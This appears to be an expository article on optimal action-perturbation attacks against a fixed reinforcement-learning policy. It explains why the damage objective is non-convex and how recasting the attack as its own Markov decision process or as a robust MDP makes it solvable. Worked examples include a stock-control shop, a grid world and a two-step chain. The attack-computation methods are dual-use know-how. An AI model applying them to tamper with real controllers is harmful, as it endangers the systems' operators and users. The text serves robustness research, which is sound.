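# Optimal action-perturbation attacks on a fixed policy in a Markov decision process: why the problem is non-convex and which reformulations make it solvable

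## The attack problem and the terms it needs

In an action-perturbation attack, an adversary changes an automated decision-maker's actions before they take effect, without altering the decision-maker itself. For example, a heating controller calls for heat, but the boiler receives an instruction to stay off. Researchers study such attacks mainly in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In the version treated here, the learning has ended and the victim's rule for choosing actions no longer changes. The adversary looks for the pattern of interference that does the most damage in the long run. In its most natural form, this search is a non-convex optimisation problem. Such problems are known for being hard to solve, though not all of them are.

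### A decision process and its return

A Markov decision process is the standard model of decisions over time. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s,a). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of choosing action a in state s.

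Russo and Proutiere (2021), in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, use stock control as an example. A shop holds at most 35 items. Each day the manager decides how many to order, at a fixed charge of 3 plus 2 per item. Holding an item costs 2 a day, and each sale brings in 4. The state is the stock, the action is the order and the reward is the day's profit. Demand in the paper is random with a mean of 6, but to keep the arithmetic simple, suppose it is always 6 and the manager always tops the stock up to 8. If a day opens with 2 items, the manager orders 6 for 15, pays 4 for holding and sells 6 for 24. The day's profit is 5, and 2 items are left.

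Daily rewards are usually combined into either a discounted return or an average return. The discounted return is the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The average return is the limit of the expected reward per step as the run gets longer. With γ = 0.95, the value Russo and Proutiere use, a steady profit of 5 a day has a discounted return of 5/(1 − 0.95) = 100 and an average return of 5.

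### The adversary's move

An adversary now sits between the manager and the supplier. The victim policy π stays fixed. The adversary's attack policy φ(ā|s,a) gives the probability of executing ā when the victim intended a in state s. The adversary may replace a only with actions from an admissible set. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) breaks the interaction into small steps. When the adversary changes only actions, the steps are as follows.

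1. The environment is in state s, which both the victim and the adversary observe.
2. The victim draws an intended action a from π(·|s).
3. The adversary sees a and draws ā from φ(·|s,a), staying inside the admissible set.
4. The environment executes ā and moves to a new state s′ drawn from P(·|s,ā).
5. The step yields its reward, and the cycle starts again from s′.

The adversary tries to maximise damage, usually defined as the negative of the victim's return. McMahan and colleagues also allow other aims, such as making the victim's actions match a target policy as often as possible. In the basic problem the adversary knows P, r and π.

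Suppose the adversary in the shop can only cancel orders. On the first day the shop sells its 2 remaining items and makes 4 instead of 5. From the second day it has nothing to sell and makes nothing, so the discounted return drops from 100 to 4. Measuring the attack by its immediate effect would count only 1 of the 96 lost.

That calculation assumes that the reward depends on the executed action, as it does for McMahan and colleagues. Russo and Proutiere instead compute the reward from the state and the *intended* action. (A remark on limitations in their appendix states the reverse, but their equations and proofs use the intended action.) Under their rule, the same cancellations do this shop no damage. When the manager faces an empty shelf and orders 8, the formula credits the usual profit, 24 in sales less 19 for the order, even if the order is cancelled. An adversary who may inflate orders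 can still do damage by, for example, changing the order of 6 to 33, so that the next day opens with 29 items that cost 58 to hold.

Under the intended-action rule, an attack can do harm only by changing the next state. Russo and Proutiere prove that the loss in discounted return is at most 2γR/(1 − γ)² times the largest total variation distance between the next-state distributions of an intended action and its replacement. Here R is the largest possible reward, and total variation distance is the biggest difference in probability that two distributions give to any event. The bound does not depend on π, which they take as a hint that vulnerability depends mostly on the environment, so that a robust policy may not always exist. The bound is weak support for that conclusion because it is often too loose to be informative. At γ = 0.95 the factor is 760R, but the discounted return is at most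 20R when rewards lie between 0 and R, so the bound is informative only for distances below 1/38.

The damage an adversary can do also depends on whether it sees the victim's intended action a or only the state s. If the victim never randomises, an adversary that knows π can work out a from s, so seeing a gives it no advantage. Otherwise, seeing a can help it considerably. In *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025), the adversary sees only the state and adds a perturbation δ to the action. Let Q(s,a) be the victim's expected return after executing a in s, with the adversary active from then on. This adversary must choose one δ for all intended actions, so it achieves min_δ E_a[Q(s,a+δ)]. An adversary that sees a can choose a different δ for each action and achieves E_a[min_δ Q(s,a+δ)], which is never larger. For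 example, suppose a vehicle avoids an obstacle at 0 by swerving to −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the adversary can push it by at most 1. The adversary causes a collision every time if it sees the intended action, but only half the time if it doesn't.

The last choice is which actions ā may replace the intended action a. Russo and Proutiere allow every ā within a fixed distance of a, so with a limit of 3, an order of 6 can become anything from 3 to 9. McMahan and colleagues let the allowed set depend on the state as well. In their experiment, a victim crosses a 10-by-10 grid with lava cells, and the adversary may interfere only in two unguarded corner regions. The optimal action attack reduced the victim's return from 3 to −160. Limits like these are called rectangular, meaning that they apply independently at each state, or at each state and intended action.

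### Three forms of interference

The protocol above allows free replacement, meaning that the adversary may substitute any admissible action at every step. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) introduces two milder forms of attack.

In their probabilistic model the adversary takes control with a fixed probability α at each step, so that the executed action follows the mixture (1 − α)π(·|s) + απ̄(·|s), with π̄ the adversary's own policy. They compare this to a sudden push on a robot. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, give the worst case for a fixed victim over a finite number of steps:

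V_h(s) = (1 − α) Σ_a π(a|s) Q_h(s,a) + α min_a Q_h(s,a)

Here h counts the steps, and Q_h(s,a) is the reward at step h plus the expected value of V at step h + 1. V is zero after the last step, so one backward pass through the steps computes every value. Seeing the intended action does not help the adversary in this model, because chance decides when the adversary has control, and it then discards the intended action anyway.

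An adversary that could choose when to interfere would be stronger. Suppose the victim picks each of two actions with probability 0.5, and α = 0.2. The mixture can lower the first action's probability only to 0.4. An adversary that sees the intended action can lower it to 0.3 by interfering only when the victim chose the first action, while still interfering on 20 per cent of all steps.

The noisy model of Tessler and colleagues is for continuous actions such as motor torques. At every step, the environment executes (1 − α)a + αā, which blends the policy's action a with the adversary's action ā. The effect resembles a constant force, such as the extra weight of a robot that is heavier than its designers assumed. Nie and colleagues use the additive form a + δ, where no component of δ exceeds ε in magnitude. Suppose a shop sells flour by weight, and the manager wants a delivery of 6 kilos while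 the adversary wants none. Under free replacement, the delivery is 0 kilos. With α = 0.1, it is 0 on one day in ten and 6 on the others under the probabilistic model, and 5.4 every day under the noisy model.

All three forms differ from an attack by false observations, in which the adversary alters only what the victim perceives, as in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020). The victim acts on the false state, but the environment moves on from the true one. The adversary can therefore obtain only actions that the victim would choose in some state. For example, a manager who tops up stock to 8 items will not order 33, whatever false stock count the manager sees. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (Panda, Perrusquía and Guo, 2025) studies drones that receive forged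 satellite-positioning signals. Under fixed forgeries, the best of its robust baselines completed only about 20 to 24 per cent of missions, fewer than a policy with no hardening, so robustness to one kind of disturbance may not carry over to another.

Another kind of attacker is an opponent that shares the victim's environment but does not tamper with the victim's inputs or actions. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained simulated humanoids that reliably beat well-trained opponents through behaviour that looked random and uncoordinated. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to settings with many parties, including a driving simulator.

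### Why a defender solves the attacker's problem

The victim's return under any particular attack is only an upper bound on its worst-case return. A weak attack therefore makes a policy look more robust than it is, and can make the less robust of two policies look better. Suppose policy A has a return of 80 under a weak attack and policy B has 60, while their true worst cases are 10 and 50. A tester who runs only the weak attack would choose A, even though its worst-case return is 40 lower than B's.

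*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack on observations, partly to give owners a measure of their agents' worst-case performance. That measure is hard to obtain in practice. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) ran 432 configurations of PA-AD against each of six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5 per cent for each defence. A configuration that breaks one defence may have little effect on another, so a tester has to tune the attack again for each defence. The paper eventually evaluated each agent against more than 2,300 learned attackers, but even that many cannot rule out a stronger one that nobody trained.

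Within the limits of the model, no attack with the same admissible sets and the same reward rule does more damage than an exact optimum. McMahan and colleagues argue that if a defence is built against known attacks, attackers and defenders will keep adapting to each other, so a defender should prepare for the worst admissible attack instead. In their grid world, the resulting policy passes between the two unguarded regions and keeps the full return of 3.

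### Convex, non-convex, easy, hard

Whether anyone can find that optimum depends on the shape of the problem and on the amount of computation it takes. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A function f is convex if, for all points u and v and every λ between 0 and 1,

f(λu + (1 − λ)v) ≤ λf(u) + (1 − λ)f(v),

so that its graph never rises above the chord between two points. With the inequality reversed the function is concave, and a linear function is both.

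A point is a local optimum if no nearby point is better, and a global optimum if no point anywhere is better. In a convex program, which maximises a concave function (or minimises a convex one) over a convex set, every local optimum is global. If u is a local maximum of a concave function f, no point v in the set can have a higher value, because then even a tiny step from u towards v would raise f. An algorithm that keeps improving on its current point therefore cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is worse than the global one.

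Difficulty is a separate question, about running time. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. For the shop with 36 stock levels and 36 possible orders, a table of every combination of stock, intended order, executed order and next stock has about 1.7 million entries. But under free replacement the adversary has 36 choices for each of 1,296 pairs of stock and intended order, so the number of attack policies without randomisation has 2,017 digits, which is too many to try one by one.

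A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP, the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of "yes" in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists. NP-hardness concerns a problem's worst cases, and many individual cases may still be easy.

A non-convex problem is not necessarily NP-hard. For example, minimising (ln x)² over positive x is a non-convex problem because the curve bends downwards beyond x ≈ 2.72, but substituting u = ln x turns the function into u², which is convex. Mathematicians say a problem has hidden convexity when a change of variables makes it convex. Other non-convex problems are easy for different reasons, and some convex programs are NP-hard because even testing whether a point belongs to the convex set can be hard.

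McMahan and colleagues show that, in the basic case, an adversary can compute an optimal attack in polynomial time by treating the victim as part of the environment, which turns the attack problem into an ordinary Markov decision process. Finding an optimal defence is NP-hard, even approximately, if the adversary can also falsify observations. If it cannot, and the state is fully observable, their algorithms find an optimal defence in polynomial time.

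The original formulation is still non-convex. The set of policies that the adversary searches is convex, because the entry-by-entry average of any two attack policies that respect the same admissible sets also respects them. The non-convexity must therefore come from the damage.

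## Why the damage is non-convex in the attack policy

Two decisions are enough to make the damage non-convex. In a two-step chain, the victim always plays "hold" and the adversary may replace "hold" with "push". In the first state, the adversary pushes with probability x, and a push leads to the second state. There it pushes with probability y, and a push causes a failure with damage 1. Holding in either state ends the run without damage. Failure requires both pushes, so the expected damage is xy.

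The adversary maximises damage, so its problem would be a convex program only if the damage were concave in the attack. Each attack is written as a pair (x, y). The attacks (0, 0) and (1, 1) do damage of 0 and 1, so a concave function would be at least 0.5 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), but the damage there is only 0.25. The damage is not convex either, because (1, 0) and (0, 1) have the same midpoint and both do no damage, so a convex function would be at most 0 there.

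The shortfall on the diagonal arises because averaging two attack policies entry by entry gives an adversary that randomizes separately in each state. When one policy pushes in both states and the other in neither, the averaged policy tosses a fresh coin in each state and causes a failure only if it pushes in both, which happens a quarter of the time. The average of the two damages is one half, which is the damage done by an adversary that tosses a single coin at the start of the run to choose between the two policies.

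An ordinary agent's return is also not concave in its policy. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) proves this with almost the same process, in which the agent earns a reward r only if it takes the right action in two successive states. If the agent takes the right action with probability 3/4 in each state, its expected reward is 9r/16. If that probability is 1/4, its expected reward is r/16. The policy halfway between these two has an expected reward of r/4, which is less than their average of 5r/16.

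### The general formula

Longer processes have the same structure. For a fixed victim and a given attack policy φ, the probability of moving from s to s′ and the expected reward in s are

P_φ(s′|s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a) P(s′|s,ā)

r_φ(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a) r(s,ā)

Both are linear in φ, so there is no curvature yet. It appears when the rewards of different steps are added up. Let V be the list of the victim's expected discounted returns, one for each starting state. The return from any state is the reward of the current step plus γ times the return from the next state, so V = r_φ + γP_φV. If μ lists the probabilities of the starting states and I is the identity matrix, solving for V gives

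return = μᵀ(I − γP_φ)⁻¹r_φ

and the damage is the negative of this. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give a short proof that the inverse exists. Each entry of P_φv is a weighted average of the entries of v, so no entry of γP_φv can be larger in size than γ times the largest entry of v. A non-zero v therefore never equals γP_φv, which is all that invertibility requires.

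The inverse also equals the infinite sum I + γP_φ + γ²P_φ² + …, an expansion that *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (Dadashi, Ali Taïga and colleagues, 2019) uses in its proofs. The t-th power of P_φ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another in exactly t steps. Each probability is a sum over paths, and each path contributes a product of t transition probabilities. Each transition probability depends on the adversary's choice in the state where the transition starts, so the inverse adds up products of the adversary's choices at successive steps.

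For the two-step chain, we count damage instead of reward and keep only the two states where the adversary has a choice. The expected immediate damage is 0 in the first state and y in the second. The only non-zero entry of P_φ is x, the probability of moving from the first state to the second, so P_φ² and all higher powers are zero and the sum has only two terms. The expected total damage from the first state is therefore 0 + γxy, or xy without discounting.

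Under Russo and Proutiere's intended-action rule, r_φ does not depend on the attack, but P_φ still does, so the products remain.

When a run can return to a state it has already visited, the products contain powers of the same choice, and the sum can have infinitely many terms. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (Müller and Montúfar, 2021) shows that the return is still a ratio of two polynomials in the policy. If two policies differ in k states, the return along the straight line between them is a ratio of polynomials of degree at most k. The theorem is about an agent that chooses its own actions, but it also applies to attacks, because the adversary's choices in a state affect only that state's row of P_φ and its entry in r_φ, as an agent's own choices would.

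### Changing the attack in one state

With k = 1 the return is a ratio of two linear functions. Suppose each step pays the victim 1, γ = 0.9, and a push ends the run once the victim has collected that step's reward. If the adversary pushes with probability p at every step, the return satisfies V = 1 + 0.9(1 − p)V, so

V = 1/(0.1 + 0.9p)

The return is 10 at p = 0, 1.82 at p = 0.5 and 1 at p = 1, so pushing half the time does about 91 per cent of the harm of pushing all the time.

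The damage can also be convex in the attack probability. In an example from Dadashi and colleagues, an agent earns 1 when it leaves a state and nothing while it stays. If the victim tries to leave at every step and the adversary blocks each attempt with probability p, the return with γ = 0.9 is (1 − p)/(1 − 0.9p). This equals 1, 0.91 and 0 at p = 0, 0.5 and 1, so blocking half the time does only 9 per cent of the damage of blocking all the time. Even a single attacked state can therefore make the damage non-concave if the run keeps returning to it.

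In both examples, though, more interference always does more damage. A return of the form (a + bp)/(c + dp) has slope (bc − ad)/(c + dp)². Since c + dp is never zero for p between 0 and 1, and bc − ad does not depend on p, the slope is either always zero or always has the same sign. An optimal attack therefore exists at p = 0 or p = 1.

Dadashi and colleagues prove a stronger version, which they call the line theorem. If a policy changes in only one state, the returns from all starting states rise or fall together, whatever the number of actions. The best and worst such policies are deterministic in that state.

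The adversary therefore never needs to randomise in the basic problem. Given any attack policy, we can go through the states one by one and replace the attack in each with the best deterministic choice. The damage never falls, and the resulting policy is deterministic. This argument needs rectangular limits, since otherwise changing the attack in one state might force a change in another.

When an attack changes in several states at once, the damage may not even change monotonically. Suppose the chain is modified so that a hold in the first state leads to a third state, where the attack pushes with probability z and a push also causes a failure. The damage is then xy + (1 − x)z. The attacks (x, y, z) = (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both optimal, with damage of 1, but their midpoint does damage of only 0.5.

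Describing each attack by the returns it produces, instead of by its probabilities, does not always make the problem convex. Dadashi and colleagues drew 50,000 random policies in each of four two-state Markov decision processes and plotted each policy's returns from both starting states. The resulting shapes have straight edges, but some are non-convex.

### Three sources of non-convexity

So far, the non-convexity has come only from multiplying the attack's choice probabilities across time steps. Constraints on the attack and the use of a neural network can each add more non-convexity, and the three sources have different consequences.

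Constraints matter most when they link choices in different states. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) gives an example with two states, left and right. In each state, action L leads to the left state and action R to the right. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and switching sides costs 2. The policy that minimises the discounted cost when γ exceeds 1/2 is to play R in both states.

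A decision-maker that cannot tell the two states apart must play R with the same probability θ in both. With γ = 0.9 and a start on the left, the total cost is 10 at θ = 0, rises to about 13.3 near θ = 0.35, and drops to 2 at θ = 1. A search that starts near θ = 0 and makes only small improvements ends at θ = 0, where the cost is five times the lowest possible.

The trap disappears if the decision-maker can choose its action probabilities separately in each state. It can first switch to R in the right-hand state, which leaves the cost unchanged because a run that stays on the left never gets there. It can then raise the probability of R on the left, and the cost falls steadily from 10 to 2. An adversary that must interfere in the same way in two different states faces the same kind of trap, except that it maximizes damage instead of minimizing cost.

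There can be many such traps. Müller and Montúfar study a controller that receives no observations and has two actions, so its policy is a single probability. They show that the return can have several points of zero slope between 0 and 1, though typically no more than the number of states, and they construct cases with a local maximum at each end. They also note that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard in general when the policy cannot tell some states apart.

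Other constraints are nonlinear in φ. For example, the expected number of pushes in the two-step chain is x + xy, so an upper limit on it contains the product xy. By contrast, a limit such as "push with probability at most 0.3 in this state" is linear and keeps the set of attack policies convex.

The third source is the parametrisation, the way adjustable numbers determine the attack policy. It can make a problem non-convex even when there is only one step and no constraints. Suppose the damage equals the probability of a push, and a network with two weights u and v sets that probability to 1/(1 + e^(−uv)). The weights (2, 2) and (−2, −2) both give 0.98, but their midpoint (0, 0) gives 0.5. The damage is still linear in the push probability itself.

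Non-convexity is harder to avoid in larger networks. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) calls the map from a policy's parameters to its long-run behaviour "highly non-convex" in deep reinforcement learning. When the paper instead describes the policy by how often it takes each action in each state, maximising reward becomes a linear program, which has a linear objective and linear constraints.

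A network that is too small to represent different behaviour in two states also links the choices in those states, as an explicit constraint would. Bad local optima in a trained attacker may therefore come from its architecture, even when the underlying attack problem has none.

### Why products over time do not make the problem hard

Products of unknowns can make a problem hard. Suppose every point in a network has an unknown between 0 and 1, and each link between points with unknowns u and v contributes u(1 − v) + v(1 − u) to a total. Maximising that total is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard. For a single link, the best value of u is 1 when v is below one half and 0 when v is above it, but a point with several links may need a different value for each.

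The two-step chain has no such conflict, because the slope of the damage xy with respect to y is x, which is never negative. The first choice affects how much damage a push in the second state adds, but that push never reduces the damage. The adversary can therefore set y = 1 before choosing x. A push in the first state then does damage of 1 and a hold does none, so the adversary sets x = 1.

The same separation holds in larger problems. Applied to an attack, a formula in Agarwal and colleagues gives the slope of the victim's return with respect to φ(ā|s,a) as

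d(s) π(a|s) Q(s,ā) / (1 − γ)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the run spends in s, and Q(s,ā) is again the victim's expected return after ā, under the attack. How the run reached s matters only through d(s). Because d(s) is never negative and is the same for every replacement ā, it cannot change which replacement has the lowest Q.

If runs can loop, the choices that determine Q(s,ā) may include those at earlier states, and there is no last state from which to work backwards. The separation still holds because, by a 1959 theorem of Bellman and Dreyfus that Agarwal and colleagues cite, a single policy is optimal from all starting states at once. The adversary therefore never has to accept less damage from one state to do more from another. By contrast, the policies in Bhandari and Russo's example link the choices in different states. At θ = 0, the best immediate change is to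 play R on the right and keep playing L on the left, which the link rules out.

When the adversary can choose freely in every state, it can move continuously from any policy to an optimal one without the return ever getting worse, as Müller and Montúfar show. In the two-step chain, it can start at (0, 0), raise y while the damage stays at 0, and then raise x until the damage reaches 1.

Bhandari and Russo prove that, in a finite process with all randomised policies allowed, every stationary point is a global optimum. A stationary point is one where no permitted direction gives a first-order improvement. Their proof assumes that runs can start in every state that an optimal policy visits. The two-step chain violates this assumption if all runs start in the first state. Both slopes are then zero at (0, 0), even though the damage there is at its minimum.

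## The attack as a Markov decision process of its own

In the two-step chain, both slopes are zero at (0, 0) because the run never reaches the second state. An adversary can avoid this problem by computing how much damage it could still do from each state, including states its current attack never reaches. Standard methods for solving Markov decision processes do this, so the adversary can use them once it formulates its own problem as a Markov decision process.

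Russo and Proutiere do so by counting the victim as part of the environment. Their attack MDP has four parts.

- A state is a pair (s,a), the environment's state together with the action the victim intends.
- An action is a replacement ā from the admissible set A(s,a).
- The probability of moving from (s,a) to (s′,a′) under ā is π(a′|s′)P(s′|s,ā).
- The reward is the damage done in the current step, c(s,a,ā). It equals −r(s,a) if the victim's reward depends on the intended action and −r(s,ā) if it depends on the executed one.

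After the adversary replaces an action, the environment draws the next state s′, and the victim then draws its next intended action a′. Both draws are random from the adversary's point of view, so the transition probability is the product of their probabilities.

Including the intended action in the state greatly reduces the number of choices the adversary has in each state. If the state were only the stock level, the shop's adversary would have to choose, at each level, a plan that gives a replacement for every order the manager might place. With 36 possible orders, there are 36³⁶ such plans, or about 10⁵⁶. The attack MDP instead has 1,296 states with 36 choices in each. If the manager never randomises, the stock level determines the order, so 36 states are enough.

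The same approach works when interference can fail. In *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), an attacker tries to make the models that control a physical system choose a particular action. An attacker with full control at every step only needs to find the shortest path through the system's states. When control is limited, the attacker's MDP mixes the outcome in which the manipulation works with the one in which the system behaves as it otherwise would.

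### Solving the attack backwards

Let D(s,a) be the largest expected damage the adversary can still do when the environment is in s and the victim intends a. It satisfies the Bellman equation

D(s,a) = max_{ā∈A(s,a)} [ c(s,a,ā) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′|s,ā) Σ_{a′} π(a′|s′) D(s′,a′) ]

The bracket adds the immediate damage of ā to the discounted damage still to come, on the assumption that the adversary continues optimally.

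In the two-step chain, the adversary solves the second state first. A push there does damage of 1 and a hold does none, so D = 1. In the first state, a hold ends the run with no damage and a push leads to the second state, so D = max(0, γ·1) = γ. The optimal attack therefore pushes in both states. The adversary never has to optimize the product xy, because it fixes y before choosing x.

If runs can loop, there is no last state to start from. Value iteration instead starts from any guess for D, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation and repeats this update with the result. If two guesses differ by at most δ at every state, they differ by at most γδ after one update, because averaging and taking a maximum never increase the largest difference and the discount shrinks it. The updates therefore converge to a single solution from any initial guess.

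In the earlier example, the victim earns 1 on leaving a state and the adversary can block each attempt. With γ = 0.9, the victim's worst return satisfies V = min(1, 0.9V). Starting from a guess of 1, the sweeps give 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and so on, approaching the true value of 0. Policy iteration reaches 0 faster. It starts with an attack that never blocks, which gives a return of 1. A single block would lower that to 0.9, so the adversary switches to always blocking. The return then satisfies V = 0.9V, so it is 0, and no further switch lowers it.

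*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) notes that the complexity of most algorithms for discounted problems scales with 1/(1 − γ). For the shop, with γ = 0.95, value iteration needs 135 sweeps to cut the initial error by a factor of 1,000. Each sweep takes about 47,000 multiplications, because the adversary can compute the future damage of each executed order once per stock level and reuse it for every intended order. The total is about 6.3 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in well under a second.

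### Why the best attack needs neither memory nor chance

The damage changes monotonically when the attack changes in one state, which already showed that the adversary need not randomise. The Bellman equation gives a stronger result. Suppose an adversary picks its replacements in any way it likes, perhaps by remembering the whole run, watching the clock or tossing coins. Whatever it picks at a given step,

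immediate damage + γ × expected D at the next step ≤ D at the current step,

because D is the maximum over all admissible replacements. Multiply the inequality for step t by γᵗ and add up the first T steps. The intermediate D terms cancel, so the expected damage over those steps is at most the starting D minus γᵀ times the expected D at step T. That last term vanishes as T grows. No attack can therefore do more damage than the starting value of D.

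An attack that always uses the same maximising replacement at each pair (s,a) turns every inequality into an equality, so it reaches this bound. It is deterministic, and it is stationary because the replacement depends only on the current pair, not on the time or the past.

The argument requires a separate admissible set for each state and intended action, because a maximiser is chosen for each pair without regard to the others. A rule such as "push in at most one of the two states" would forbid the attack found in the chain.

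Limits on probabilities and fixed deadlines change the result slightly. If the adversary may push with probability at most 0.3 in each state of the chain, its best attack pushes with probability 0.3. If the run has a fixed length, the best replacement can depend on how many steps remain, so the adversary has to include that number in the state. In the grid world of McMahan and colleagues, 100 cells and 20 steps give 2,000 combinations.

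### Four decisions in every step

An adversary may be able to tamper with more than actions, so McMahan and colleagues build a more general process, which they call a meta-MDP. It splits each time step into four sub-steps, and the adversary makes one decision in each.

| Sub-step | What the adversary knows | What it may change | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | state s | the state itself | the environment generates an observation o |
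| 2 | s, o | the observation | the victim receives the observation, changed or not, and draws an intended action a |
| 3 | s, o, a | the action | the environment generates a reward r |
| 4 | s, o, executed action, r | the reward the victim receives | the environment moves to s′ |

At each sub-step, the adversary's state contains everything that has happened since the time step began, including its own earlier changes. Previous time steps don't matter, so the process is Markov and the adversary doesn't need to remember them during a run.

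The adversary collects its own reward only at sub-step 4. The meta-MDP discounts each sub-step by γ^(1/4), so that the four sub-steps of one time step together discount by γ. With γ = 0.95, the discount per sub-step is about 0.987. Three sub-steps pass before the first reward, so every reward is also multiplied by γ^(3/4). This scales the value of all attacks equally and does not affect which one is best.

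The number of states in the meta-MDP is

|S| + |S||O| + |S||O||A| + |S||O||A||R|

where S, O, A and R are the sets of states, observations, actions and possible rewards. (The paper's bound leaves out all but the last term, but the sum is polynomial too.) If the adversary cannot change rewards, R drops out. A shop with 36 stock levels, 36 possible observations and 36 orders then needs at most 36 + 36² + 36³ = 47,988 states.

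McMahan and colleagues use this to show that any optimal deterministic, stationary policy of the meta-MDP is an optimal attack, and that planning in the meta-MDP finds one in polynomial time, provided that rewards take finitely many values or that the adversary cannot change them. The proof is short because known theorems about MDPs apply once the attack is expressed as an ordinary MDP.

An adversary that changes only actions has a single option, "leave unchanged", at the other three sub-steps. Merging these forced moves recovers the attack MDP on pairs (s,a), with rewards that depend on the executed action.

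The sub-steps also help when there are too many states to list. In a linear MDP, each transition probability P(s′|s,a) is the inner product of a feature vector for (s,a) and another vector for s′, and algorithms can work with these vectors instead of a full table. An attack on observations breaks this structure if the adversary treats a whole time step as one move, because a false observation o† then leads to s′ with probability Σ_a π(a|o†)P(s′|s,a), which multiplies the policy's features by the environment's. With a separate sub-step for each draw, the meta-MDP is linear whenever the environment and the victim policy both are, and its feature vectors need at most one more entry than the longer of theirs.

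The split is unnecessary for attacks on actions alone. The adversary's choice affects π(a′|s′)P(s′|s,ā) only through the features of (s,ā), so the simpler attack MDP is already linear.

### Greedy attacks

Many published attacks choose each replacement action by a simple rule, without planning ahead. The simplest rule is to maximise immediate damage, which amounts to solving the Bellman equation with γ = 0. In the two-step chain, a push in the first state has no immediate effect, so an adversary following this rule has no reason to push. If a hold in the first state reduced the victim's reward by 0.1, the adversary would hold, gaining 0.1 immediately and giving up a later gain of 1.

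A less crude rule picks the replacement with the lowest Q-value under the victim's policy. Q-values include later rewards, so Russo and Proutiere are too harsh when they describe this rule as equivalent to minimising the immediate reward. Its flaw is that the Q-values are calculated as if the adversary will leave the victim alone afterwards. In the chain, a victim left alone in the second state holds and suffers no damage, so a push in the first state still looks pointless.

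*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* constructs a process in which this rule makes the adversary do the wrong thing. From a start state s₀, action a₁ leads to s₁ and action a₂ leads to s₂. In either state, the victim chooses between a₁ and a₂ again and collects a reward, after which the run ends. The adversary can shift the victim's action probabilities in each state by a limited amount. The following numbers satisfy the paper's general conditions on the rewards.

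The victim picks each action with probability 0.5 in every state, and the adversary can change that probability by up to 0.3. An adversary that sees the intended action can make the full 0.3 shift by replacing the unwanted action 60 per cent of the time the victim picks it. In s₁ the rewards for a₁ and a₂ are 10 and 0, and in s₂ they are 5 and 4.

| | Expected reward, victim left alone | Expected reward under attack |
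|---|---|---|
| From s₁ | 5 | 2 |
| From s₂ | 4.5 | 4.2 |

Without an attack, the victim does better in s₁ than in s₂, so the rule steers it away from s₁ by lowering the probability of a₁ in s₀ to 0.2. In s₁ and s₂, the rule works as intended and lowers the probability of the higher reward. The victim's expected return is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 4.2 = 3.76, compared with 4.75 without an attack.

But the adversary can do the most harm in s₁. The optimal attack raises the probability of a₁ in s₀ to 0.8, and the return drops to 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 4.2 = 2.44. The greedy adversary lowers the return by 0.99 out of a possible 2.31. It would have done better not to interfere in s₀, which would have given a return of 3.1.

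In general, the gap between the two attacks is 2ε₀(V₂ − V₁), where ε₀ is the largest shift in s₀ and V₁ and V₂ are the returns from s₁ and s₂ under attack. The paper's conditions require the return from s₁ to be lower than the return from s₂ under attack, but higher without one. The greedy attack is suboptimal even when the adversary can replace actions freely. It forces the victim into s₂, for a return of 4, while the optimal attack sends it to s₁, for a return of 0.

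The paper gives similar counterexamples for other rules. An adversary that lowers the probability of the victim's best action can steer the victim away from a trap. Knowing the truly worst action may not be enough either if the adversary can raise its probability by only ε, because that probability has to come from other actions. Taking it from a mediocre action instead of the best one makes the attack weaker than it could be.

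The optimal attack also works step by step, picking the replacement action with the highest value at each pair (s,a). Unlike the greedy rules, it uses values that account for later attacks.

### The same attack as an uncertain environment

In a robust Markov decision process, the transition probabilities are known only to lie in some uncertainty set, and the decision-maker prepares for the worst of them. Researchers developed the model for decisions based on scarce data, not for attacks. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (Li, Kuhn and Sutter, 2023) calls the search for the worst transition probabilities under a fixed policy "robust policy evaluation". Attacking a fixed policy is a special case of this search.

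Suppose first that rewards depend on the intended action. Under an attack φ, the next state after the victim intends a in s follows the distribution

P_φ(·|s,a) = Σ_ā φ(ā|s,a) P(·|s,ā)

P_φ(·|s,a) is a weighted average of the rows P(·|s,ā), one for each admissible replacement ā. If the adversary can choose any weights, it can produce exactly the distributions in the convex hull of these rows, U(s,a). The victim's return under the attack equals its return with no attack in an environment whose transition probabilities are P_φ. The most damaging attack therefore corresponds to the worst environment for the victim among those whose transition distributions each lie in the corresponding set U(s,a).

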